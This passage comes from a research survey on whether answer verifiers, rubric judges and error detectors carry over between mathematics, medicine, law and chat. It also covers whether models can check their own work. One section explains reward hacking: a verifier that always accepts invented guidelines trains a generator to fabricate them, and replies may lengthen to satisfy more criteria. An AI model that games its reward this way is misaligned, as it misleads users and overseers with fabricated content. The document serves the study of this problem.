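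*MedPRMBench* (2026) tests transfer between mathematics and medicine more directly, and finds that it works much better from medicine to mathematics than the other way. Step verifiers trained on mathematics missed most clinical errors. But training a verifier built on Qwen3-8B only on medical steps raised its F1 score on ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark, from 10.8 to 55.3 out of 100. F1 penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The verifier ranked fourth among ten step verifiers, although the others had trained on mathematics.

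One plausible explanation is that Qwen3-8B had already learned a lot of mathematics, but not how to go through a solution and mark its first mistake. Either medical or mathematical examples could teach that skill, which would then carry over to other subjects. But mathematical examples don't teach the knowledge needed to check work in those subjects, such as which drugs are dangerous together.

The ability to check steps in one kind of problem doesn't always carry over well to another, though. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a step verifier on artificial symbolic problems and tested it on the mathematics in ProcessBench. Its F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, so it was still improving but remained a poor verifier.

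The best evidence on law comes from *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025). The three work at Thomson Reuters, which supplied non-public legal data. They tested seven verifiers on five sets of multiple-choice law questions, using Llama models of three sizes as generators. They used both best-of-N selection and tree search, in which a step verifier's scores for unfinished solutions determine which ones the generator continues.

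The table shows the average change relative to a majority vote over 16 answers.

| Verifier and method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and general training, 70B, best-of-N | +4.46% | +2.22% | +1.20% |
| Training on many subjects, 8B, best-of-N | +2.94% | +0.16% | +1.56% |
| Mathematics training only, 72B, tree search | +4.00% | +2.00% | −0.06% |

With the two smaller generators, the verifier trained only on mathematics helped almost as much as the one trained on law. This is the clearest sign of transfer from mathematics to law, but it could simply reflect the verifier's size. A 72-billion-parameter model was trained on far more text about law than an 8-billion-parameter one, so it may be better at recognising good answers. Among small step verifiers, the one trained on many subjects, including law, consistently beat the one trained on mathematics.

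Legal training data also helped more in large verifiers. At 8 billion parameters, the verifier with legal training was barely better than general ones, but at 70 billion it was better on many of the benchmarks. The increase in size also brought substantial gains by itself.

The benefit mostly shrank as the generator improved. With the 70-billion-parameter generator, almost all of the legal verifier's advantage came from one benchmark, a version of LEXam with 32 options per question. It beat a majority vote by 10.2% there, but averaged about 1% worse on the other four benchmarks. The mathematics verifier gained more on LEXam, 12.4%, but accuracy there was only about 20%, so even that gain was roughly two percentage points.

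In their legal study, Romano and colleagues also found that the multi-subject verifier, though trained to score steps, ranked finished answers better than outcome verifiers of similar size. Lee and colleagues found no such advantage for step labels outside mathematics. Their comparison is more reliable on this point because they held the base model and the questions fixed, while the legal study compared existing verifiers with different training data. The legal result shows transfer from scoring steps to ranking answers rather than from mathematics to law, since the verifier's training already included law.

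### Rewarding mathematics, improving conversation

A verifier that works in only one subject could still help in others if a generator trained with it improves there too. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this with copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet trained for conversation. They trained each copy on 5,000 prompts with the same method. Depending on the copy, the prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), open-ended chat requests, or a mixture.

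There were two main kinds of reward. A verifier compared the model's final answer with an answer key. A reward model, trained on human preferences, scored the whole reply without access to the key.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
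| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 65.9 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 73.7 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 61.2 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 76.6 | 54.0 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 84.8 | 80.3 | 48.8 |

Training on chat with the reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. On Arena-Hard, mathematics training brought about 70% of the gain that chat training did, and on AlpacaEval 2 it brought 45%, though Yin and colleagues stress that verifier-trained models levelled off well below the best chat scores. Mathematics training also improved code by 24 points, with almost no programming among the prompts. These results count against Narayanan and colleagues' doubt that the newer training methods would bring broad gains, at least for a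 small model with little earlier training.

Training on a mix of mathematics and chat prompts with one reward model kept the mathematics gains and most of the chat gains. Training on mathematics first and chat second gave the highest mathematics score. In the reverse order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2.

The training may have brought out ability that the model already had instead of teaching it anything new. Training on a thousand chat prompts raised the mathematics score to 76.4 and the code score to 83.5, and a thousand prompts seem too few to teach that much programming. A model that has already had such training would probably improve less.

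The chat scores also depend on the judge, a Qwen model that compares replies. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same replies, the best AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, though the models it ranked stayed in the same order. Both sets of scores measure which replies the judge prefers, not whether they are accurate.

### Marking with rubrics

Chat judges usually give one overall verdict, while a rubric-based reward adds up a judge's marks on separate criteria. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, each criterion has a weight, and a reply's score is

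$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j*, and $V_j$ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Suppose a reply earns 5 points for naming symptoms that need urgent care and 3 for asking about other medicines, and loses 4 for recommending a dose without asking the patient's weight. A reply that names the symptoms but also recommends the dose scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. If the judge overlooks the dose, the score jumps to 0.625.

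*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether a probe trained on Qwen3-1.7B with labelled science rubrics could also apply medical rubrics. Without any medical labels, it reached an F1 score of 0.718 (out of 1) on them. A probe trained on medical labels scored higher. So some of the ability to apply criteria carries over from science to medicine, even in a very small model.

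Generators trained with rubrics also improve outside the subject they trained on. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), training on medical tasks raised a model's score by 7.4 points on hard finance tasks and 5.6 points on hard legal ones. When the system repaired the reward it had generated, the average score on these tasks rose from 18.9 to 25.5 out of 100, which is still far too low for dependable professional advice. Without the repair, the average rose by only 1.2 points.

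Gains may be larger in subjects close to the one a model was trained on. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used rubrics to train models to write research plans. The trained models beat the original model in every subject, including subjects outside their training. The model trained on medicine did especially well in quantitative biology, and the one trained on machine learning did well in computer science and electrical engineering. All the models scored lowest in mathematics.

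### Which kind of transfer each study shows

These studies differ in whether the subject changed, whether the form of the answer changed, and whether the researchers tested the verifier or the generator it had trained.

| Change | New subject? | New kind of answer? | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams in 14 subjects to medical and law exams | No | No | Verifier |
| Mathematics to multiple-choice law | Yes | Yes | Verifier |
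| Medical reasoning steps to mathematical ones | Yes | No | Verifier |
| Science rubrics to medical rubrics | Yes, but related | No | Verifier |
| Mathematics problems to chat | Yes | Yes | Generator |
| Medical rubrics to legal and financial ones | Yes | No | Generator |

A law firm that wants to check documents needs the transfer in the second row, where both the subject and the kind of answer are new to the verifier. The successful example there, the 72-billion-parameter verifier, chose among answer options. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Romano and colleagues had their verifiers judge a legal opinion, a treatment plan or an essay. The generator results are encouraging for the general-improvement view because they suggest that *e* can fall in subjects the reward didn't cover, but they don't show what share of the remaining errors a verifier would catch.

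### Good enough to train with, too weak to approve

Some verifiers are useful for training but would be dangerous as a final check. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models with rubrics on medical, legal and financial tasks. They used 12 verifiers to provide the rewards and compared each verifier's marks with those of three leading models, which also marked the trained Qwen3 models' replies.

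The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on hard medical tasks. The middle column is calculated from the verifiers' reported precision. It is close to the residual error for a user who relied on the verifier's approval, except that it counts criteria instead of whole replies, and some criteria describe faults.

| Verifier used in training | Criteria marked as met that the leading models marked as not met | Score after training |
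|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 43% | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 54% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 0.08 |

Training with Gemma 4 26B as the verifier more than doubled the model's score, although about a quarter of the criteria Gemma marked as met were not met according to the three leading models. Marking 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of those three. Averaged over all three fields, models trained with Gemma scored within 0.01 of those trained with the best verifier.

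Training can tolerate so many mistakes because random ones largely average out over thousands of verdicts, as they do when a weak rater compares whole translation systems. If an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, right answers earn 1 − *f* on average and wrong ones earn 1 − *r*. The difference is

$$(1-f)-(1-r) = r-f$$

Suppose a verifier approves 60% of right answers (*r* = 0.6) and 20% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.2), so right answers earn 0.4 more on average. Over 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, the measured difference would nearly always fall between 0.36 and 0.44, which is clear enough to show which kind of answer to encourage. But if the same verifier checks single answers from a generator that is wrong 20% of the time, about 8% of the answers it approves will be wrong.

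Averaging doesn't help if the verifier keeps making the same mistake. Suppose it catches most errors but always accepts answers that confidently cite an invented guideline. Those answers would score 1 every time, while right answers would score 0.8 on average, so training would teach the generator to invent guidelines. This flaw wouldn't be visible in the overall values of *r* and *f*.

The failures in the table show that a verifier's overall agreement with the leading models can mislead. Qwen3 8B agreed with them more closely than Qwen3 Next 80B did, yet training with it halved the score. Smaller Qwen3 models also got worse with this verifier, so self-judging can't be the whole explanation, and Plesner and colleagues don't know the cause. LFM2 24B helped the 8-billion-parameter model but ruined the smallest one, whose average reply shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

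*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure when the answers were formulas, matrices and other complex expressions. The verifiers had the answer key and only had to decide whether the model's answer was equivalent to it. One small verifier agreed with people on 83% of a set of difficult cases, but training with it lowered a model's average score from 13.3 to 9.5. Training with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 95%, raised the score from 13.3 to 31.8. When most answers were plain numbers, every verifier raised the score to about 29 or 30. So a verifier that is accurate enough for training on one task may do harm on another.

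The results with cheap medical, legal and financial verifiers may also look better than they are. Two experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's medical marks and found no errors, but nobody checked the rest, and the leading models may share weaknesses with the cheap verifiers. In the legal and financial runs, replies grew from around 2,000 tokens to almost the 5,000-token limit, whichever verifier supplied the rewards. Plesner and colleagues didn't test whether the replies had become more thorough or the generators had learned that longer replies satisfy more criteria.

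Aggarwal and colleagues reduce the risk by training the judge on answers from the generator, the model it will later be used to train. Their 32-billion-parameter judge reasons before it gives a score. For mathematics, it learned from the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, and judges trained on another model's answers gave less useful rewards. The method also improved how well models followed open-ended instructions, and it beat ordinary reward models on both kinds of task. It worked only when the judge was much stronger than the generator, which is hard to arrange for the most capable models.

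## Do models carry a general signal of their own errors?

For many new tasks, someone has to find or build a new catalogue, inverse task or trained judge. A signal inside the model would avoid that effort, which makes it the best candidate for a check that works everywhere. If a model's activity looked different whenever it was wrong, whether about a court case, a drug dose or a translation, one detector could monitor everything it wrote.

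Researchers have looked for one in a model's repeated answers, in the confidence it states, and in its activations.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model asked the same question ten times may give several different answers. The answers should mostly agree if the model has learned the fact and vary more if it hasn't. Comparing their wording isn't a reliable way to check whether they agree, because "1932" and "the bridge opened in 1932" are the same answer, while "1932" and "1923" look almost identical but are different answers.

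Semantic entropy deals with this by sorting the replies into groups that mean the same thing. If $p_k$ is the share of replies in group *k*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose the question is when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. If all ten replies give 1932, the entropy is 0. If six give 1932, three give 1923 and one gives 1930, it is 0.90. A user would pick a cut-off and distrust any answer whose entropy is above it. This version needs only the model's text, so it works with any chatbot, but it requires generating ten answers to each question.

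Semantic entropy needs no training, so it isn't tied to a training task. *CHORD* reports that its average AUROC across seven benchmarks was between 0.69 and 0.72 for each of eight models. The benchmarks included factual questions, conversation, mathematics, code and tool use, so semantic entropy is moderately useful across a wide range of tasks. Model size made little difference, with an average of 0.70 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 0.72 for one with 70 billion.

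Other results are less consistent across tasks. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.71 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but 0.50, no better than guessing, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *CHORD* reports almost the same figure for that model on TriviaQA but 0.73 on GSM8K. The gap on GSM8K probably comes from how the two teams ran the method on worked solutions, for instance whether they grouped replies by the final number or by the whole text. A published score may therefore not hold for another version of the method, even with the same model and questions.

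Agreement also can't reveal an error that the model repeats. Tong and colleagues describe a model that had to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. They suggest that its training had linked the record label more strongly to Clapton. They also tested semantic entropy on similar questions about scientists, using only those for which they had confirmed that the model had learned the relevant facts, and its AUROC was 0.52. An early mistake in a long answer can also go undetected, because continuations that build on it may agree with one another.

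### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the model for its confidence takes less work. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues used P(True), the probability a model gives to "yes" when asked to verify its own answer. In many later studies, researchers ask the model for a numerical confidence score along with its answer.

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) did this with twelve models and scored whether the numbers would help a user decide when to rely on an answer. It uses the earlier scoring rule, in which the penalty for a wrong answer sets the confidence a model needs before it should answer. If *t* is that threshold, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*). More cautious users have higher thresholds, so *BAS* averages the score over every *t* between 0 and 1.

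A model that states confidence *s* answers for every user whose threshold is below *s*. If it is right, it earns *s*. If it is wrong, it earns

$$\int_0^s -\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

A right answer at 90% confidence therefore scores 0.9, and a wrong one scores −1.40. A wrong answer scores −3.62 at 99% confidence and −0.19 at 50%. A model maximises its expected score by stating its true chance of being right. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer scores 0, so a negative average means that, over all these thresholds, users would have done better to ignore every answer.

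The table shows eight of the twelve models, with accuracy first and the BAS score second.

| Model | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Medical exam (MedQA) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9%, −0.48 | 92.1%, 0.76 | 66.7%, 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4%, −1.30 | 91.3%, 0.70 | 11.7%, −5.06 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0%, −0.66 | 91.0%, 0.74 | 75.0%, 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4%, −2.97 | 84.0%, 0.57 | 8.3%, −3.81 |
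| Mistral Large | 28.7%, −1.09 | 75.3%, 0.51 | 43.3%, −0.31 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2%, −1.26 | 84.8%, 0.57 | 30.0%, −1.42 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9%, −1.63 | 80.0%, 0.47 | 5.0%, −1.68 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5%, −3.63 | 80.8%, 0.39 | 15.0%, −6.52 |

All twelve models scored above zero on the medical exam and below zero on SimpleQA, so a user who had learned to trust a model's confidence in medicine would have been badly misled on short factual questions. None of these models is current, and newer ones may do better.

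Among the models whose size is public, larger ones tended to be more accurate and to have more useful confidence. The three Mistral models followed this pattern on SimpleQA and AIME, but the medium one did best on the medical exam. Other exceptions were larger. GPT-4o solved more than twice as many AIME problems as Mistral Small but had a far worse score because it was very confident in its wrong answers. GPT-oss-120b was less accurate than Llama 3.3 on SimpleQA but had a much better score. Accuracy explains part of the trend, since a model that is right more often earns more points even if it is no better at judging its own answers.

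Overconfidence is fairly easy to reduce. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for three candidate answers with a probability for each, its score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25. They also tried recalibration, which replaces each stated confidence with the model's accuracy at that confidence level on a labelled sample. That raised Llama's score to 0.02.

This looks like a nearly complete repair, but it isn't. A model that is right on a share *a* of questions, and states *a* as its confidence every time, scores on average

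$$a + (1-a)\ln(1-a)$$

With Llama's accuracy of 19.4%, that comes to 0.02 as well. After recalibration, the model's confidence was about as informative as assigning every answer a 19% chance of being right. It was no longer overconfident, but a user still had little idea which fifth of its answers to believe. The recalibration also required labelled answers from the same task, so it can't simply be applied to another.

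How well stated confidence ranks a model's right answers above its wrong ones also varies a lot. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, had an AUROC of 0.74 on trivia. The probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer did about as well, at 0.76, so asking the model for its confidence gained nothing there. In the tests for *CHORD*, stated confidence averaged only 0.52 to 0.55, while a simple score based on word probabilities averaged 0.64 to 0.67.

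### Looking for errors in the activations

A model may hold information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. To test this, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record its activations, mark each of its answers right or wrong, and train a probe to predict from the activations which answers are right. Once trained, the probe needs no further answers from the model, so it takes very little compute to run. But it is a general check only if it works on tasks for which nobody has labelled answers.

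Early results were discouraging. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-13B to find statements that a supplied text didn't support. The three tasks were summarizing news, holding conversations based on a given fact, and describing restaurants from a list of attributes. On the task they were trained for, the probes beat an expert human annotator at deciding which responses contained unsupported statements, but they did poorly when moved to another task.

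In a later study, Vaddi and Vaddi followed up a report that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could predict its hallucinations. They recorded how active each neuron was and how strongly it influenced the rest of the network, then trained classifiers with a penalty that forced them to rely on a small number of neurons. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The table gives the results averaged over the five models.

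| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Morality | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

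The drop in AUROC outside the training domain didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. The largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the smallest drop (0.160), but Mistral-7B had a bigger drop (0.247) than Qwen2.5-3B (0.201), and Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had the biggest (0.294). All five models are small, so the study can't show whether a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would have a more general signal.

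Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different sets of hallucination neurons. They attribute the relatively good transfer between law and science to the structured reasoning that both require. But the law and science questions were also both multiple-choice, while the finance task was to label the sentiment of a sentence and the code task was to say whether a program had a security flaw. The six domains differ in answer format as well as subject, which could explain much of the pattern of transfer.

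Some classifiers did worse than guessing. In one model, for example, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign that neurons linked to errors in code are linked to right answers in ethics. A simpler possibility is that the model answers "yes" too often about code, so that most of its "yes" answers there are wrong, while most of its "yes" answers about morality are right. A classifier that had learned to recognise "yes" instead of errors would then rank the moral answers backwards.

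The neurons also don't seem to cause the errors. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched them off, the hallucination rate changed by about 0.2 percentage points. When they retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, the two sets of selected neurons typically overlapped by less than half. Many different groups of neurons evidently carry similar information, so we don't learn much about where the model represents its errors from knowing which group a classifier relied on.

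### A probe that transfers in only one direction

Kumaran and colleagues looked for a signal just after the model's answer. Gemma answered trivia questions, then saw each question again with its own answer and had to say whether the answer was correct, yes or no. The researchers read the activations at the line break after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so at that point it had not yet reached the instruction to check the answer. A probe trained on those activations still predicted the later yes or no with an AUROC of 0.986, so the model had apparently evaluated its answer before it reached the request.

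They repeated this with MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They used only the neutral pairs because the model rarely changed its answer on the rest.

| Probe trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.986 | 0.587 |
| Inference | 0.934 | 0.868 |

The probe trained on inference worked better on trivia than on inference, but the probe trained on trivia barely worked on inference. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the inference probe detected a general feature of the model's judgement, while the trivia probe depended on features specific to trivia.

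This is good evidence that the two tasks share something, but the probe predicts the model's verdict, which is often wrong. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct trivia answers and 68% of its incorrect ones. It got 24.5% of the questions wrong, so these rates imply that about 18% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Filtering answers with a probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would leave the same error rate. Gemma was better at spotting wrong answers that the researchers had planted, which fits the earlier finding that models are poor judges of their own work.

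The activations also held some information about whether the model could correct a mistake. Among wrong trivia answers that Gemma changed, a probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61, while the model's stated confidence was close to useless. On the inference task, the probe scored 0.86. When the researchers applied each probe to the other task, the scores fell to 0.55 and 0.48. So the two tasks seem to share part of the signal that an answer is wrong, but not the signal that the model can correct it. That makes sense, since correcting a fact about a film and reconsidering how two sentences relate require different knowledge.

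### Detectors that held up elsewhere

Tong and colleagues had more success by measuring how a model's preference between answers shifts when they remove words from the question, rather than measuring raw activations. In the Clapton example, removing "Warner Bros. Records" might let the model use its information about the All-Stars and switch to Stewart. If the model had answered correctly because of the All-Stars, removing them would instead leave it without a clear preference. The method removes one influential phrase, measures the shift, then repeats this with the remaining phrases. A classifier learns which patterns of shifts go with errors.

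The classifier was trained on questions about scientists and then tested, unchanged, on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. On these new subjects, it had an AUROC of 0.93 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.56 to 0.75 for three detectors based on the model's internal representations. The new questions must have been easier to judge, since the classifier scored only 0.79 on the full set of questions about scientists. They also had the same form, a choice between two named candidates, so the result shows transfer between subjects within a single kind of question. Detectors trained and tested on the same benchmark scored 0.95 on trivia and 0.92 on DROP, which asks questions about a passage, but only 0.75 on school mathematics, where an error may build up over many steps.

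The method also needs an alternative answer to compare with the model's own. For the mathematics and DROP questions, another language model had to supply it, so the signal isn't purely internal to the model being tested.

Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) use the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, which some companies make available even when they keep the activations private (*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*). Earlier detectors of this kind used only these probabilities. But the same 60–40 split may precede a factual error if the candidates are "Canberra" and "Sydney", or reflect only a choice of synonym if they are "film" and "movie". Their detector, GURI, therefore also receives a code identifying each candidate word.

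Trained and tested on the same model and dataset, GURI had an average AUROC of 0.79 on three open models, compared with 0.72 for the best detector that used only the numbers and about 0.60 for plain confidence, a simple summary of the probabilities of the words the model wrote. They then moved it to new conditions:

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The model | Better than the new model's plain confidence in 17 of 18 cases |
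| The dataset, between two sets of questions without supporting text | Better on average than the numbers-only detector, by 0.04 |
| The dataset, to or from questions with a supporting text | 0.53, close to guessing |
| Both model and dataset | No better on average than plain confidence |

The last row matters most for a general check, because a company that adopts a new model for a new task changes both at once. In that setting, a trained detector did no better than a summary of the model's own word probabilities, which needs no labels from other tasks. Goldshtein and colleagues point out that the result in the third row may partly reflect the presence of the supporting text. Their labels were also rough, because they counted any response that contained the reference answer as correct.

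*CHORD* addresses only transfer from one model to another. Ordinary probes do badly at this: when researchers trained four existing types of probe on two model families and tested them on a third, their average scores were between 0.49 and 0.52, well below those of plain word probabilities. This is unsurprising, because the neurons of separately trained models have no common order. The 500th neuron in one model doesn't correspond to the 500th in another, so a probe that reads fixed positions fails even if both models represent their errors in a similar way.

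The detector in *CHORD* instead uses relations between activations, such as how much they differ between consecutive words or between layers. Its averages on the unseen models were around 0.8, about a tenth higher than for semantic entropy. Within the Llama family, they rose with size, from 0.79 at 3 billion parameters to 0.83 at 70 billion. The detector was weakest on programming, at 0.72 to 0.76 on most of the models. These results show that separately trained models have something in common when they make mistakes, but not that a detector trained on trivia would work on code.

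### One direction for truth, or several?

These results bear on a dispute about how models represent truth. A model's activations at any moment are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Training a linear probe means finding a direction in that space that separates true statements from false ones. If the same direction worked for every subject, researchers would only need to find it once.

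Marks and Tegmark argued in 2024 that models represent truth and falsehood linearly. As Vaddi and Vaddi describe their work, probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on more complex ones, but only within similar kinds of knowledge. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler titled their 2024 paper on lie detection *Truth is Universal*. The failures that CH-Wang and colleagues and Vaddi and Vaddi found seem to conflict with this, but the two sides gave their probes different tasks. Telling whether a statement in front of the model is true is not quite the same as telling whether the model has just made a mistake. A model that "believes" a falsehood could have a direction that usually separates true statements from false ones and still place its own error on the true side.

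A failed transfer is also weaker evidence than it looks. A probe uses whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training data, and a quirk of the dataset may do that better than a general signal would. Suppose that in every task, wrong answers shift some common signal by one standard deviation. In task A, they also shift a cue that belongs to the dataset, such as the model's favourite answer option, by two standard deviations. In task B this cue means nothing. If the noise in the two measurements is independent and normally distributed, the best linear probe weights each in proportion to its shift in the training data. With **w** for those weights and **μ** for the shifts in the task it is tested on, its AUROC is

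$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives:

| Probe trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Task B | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The two tasks share a signal that would score 0.76 on both by itself. But a probe trained only on A would fall from 0.94 on A to 0.62 on the other task, and someone who saw only that drop might conclude that the tasks have nothing in common. If the cue pointed the opposite way in a third task, with a shift of one standard deviation, the same probe would score 0.38, worse than guessing, even though the common signal would still be present.

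The example also produces a one-way transfer like the one between trivia and inference. A probe trained where the misleading cue is absent performs just as well in the other setting. Another of Kumaran and colleagues' measurements fits this explanation, though it doesn't prove that they saw the same thing. The cosine between their two probes' directions was 0.13, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. That is low, but two random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions, the size of Gemma's, would typically have a cosine of only about 0.01. The comparison is rough because real activations aren't spread evenly in all directions.

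A better test would train one probe on many different tasks, so that no single quirk helped with all of them, and then try it on a task it had never seen. The training method in *CHORD* does this for models by repeatedly treating one of the training models as new. Without that step, the average on the smallest Llama model fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Whether a detector transfers therefore depends a good deal on how it is trained, at least between models. If a probe trained on dozens of different tasks still failed on a new one, that would be much stronger evidence against a common signal than any of the failures so far.

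Even a successful probe of this kind would probably miss some errors, because models make different kinds of errors. Tong and colleagues sorted errors into four types by testing separately what the model knew and whether its answers varied. A few errors on some benchmarks fit none of these types.

| Type of error | Trivia | School mathematics | What is most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
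| The model has learned something false | 47.6% | 7.2% | An outside source |
| The model lacks the knowledge | 37.4% | 21.0% | Variation between answers, or activations |
| Something in the question misleads it | 11.2% | 47.1% | Removing words from the question |
| Its reasoning is unstable | 2.4% | 20.0% | Variation between answers, or activations |

The sorting rules differed between benchmarks, so the percentages are only a rough guide. But if the types are real, mathematics would have a very different mixture of them than trivia, and a detector tuned to trivia could score lower there for that reason alone. Combining detectors helped on school mathematics, where adding a second kind of signal to the word-removal method raised its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.82.

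The errors in the first row are the hardest for any internal signal to detect. A model that learned the wrong opening date for a bridge may recall it as easily as a true one, repeat it ten times out of ten, and express certainty in its output, so someone would still have to look the date up. Some detectors do well on trivia despite such errors, perhaps because they learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, but this would be of little use on another task.

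## Does checking stay easier than doing as models grow?

A model with no reliable internal signal of error could still reread its answer and judge it. Supporters of the general-improvement and trained-checker views hope that models will get better at this as they grow. If judging an answer is easier than producing one, a large enough model should catch its own mistakes on any task, without a catalogue or a proof checker.

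Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of task where judging might be easier than doing. Checking a solution to a puzzle often takes much less work than finding one. People can often pick a fact, such as a name, from a list when they couldn't recall it unprompted. A reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it. These advantages have different causes, so they may not grow together.

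### How large the advantage is

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation-verification gap a formal definition. Let *J*(*f*) be the average score of the answers from generator *f*, and let *f*[*g*] stand for the same answers after verifier *g* has filtered them. Then

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[g]) - J(f)$$

If *f* and *g* are the same model, the gap is what the model gains by checking itself. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain. If filtering raises a model from 60% to 70% on a question, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 25%. If it raises the model from 90% to 94%, the gap is 4 points but the relative gap is 40%, because filtering has removed 40% of the errors.

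Researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not yet been fine-tuned as assistants, then had each model score its own answers. On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing. For the others, the relative gap rose steadily with training compute, at least when the model reasoned before scoring. The absolute gap did not show this trend.

The gap mostly vanished on two other tasks. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models in percentage points. The factual questions come from Natural Questions, and the sudokus have a four-by-four grid.

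| Parameters | Factual accuracy | Gap | Sudoku accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Song and colleagues expected the factual result, since a model that never learned a fact can't recognise it. The sudoku result is more surprising, because Wei had used sudoku as one of his examples of a task that is easy to check. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and that the models had probably seen people check mathematics during training but not sudokus. A task that is easy to check in principle can therefore still be too hard for a particular model to check.

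Song and colleagues also had models check one another. Larger verifiers widened the gap and larger generators narrowed it, so the two effects work against each other when both grow. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators make subtler errors. They also found that easier problems help a verifier recognise right answers but don't predictably help it reject wrong ones.

### Reasoning models and self-checking

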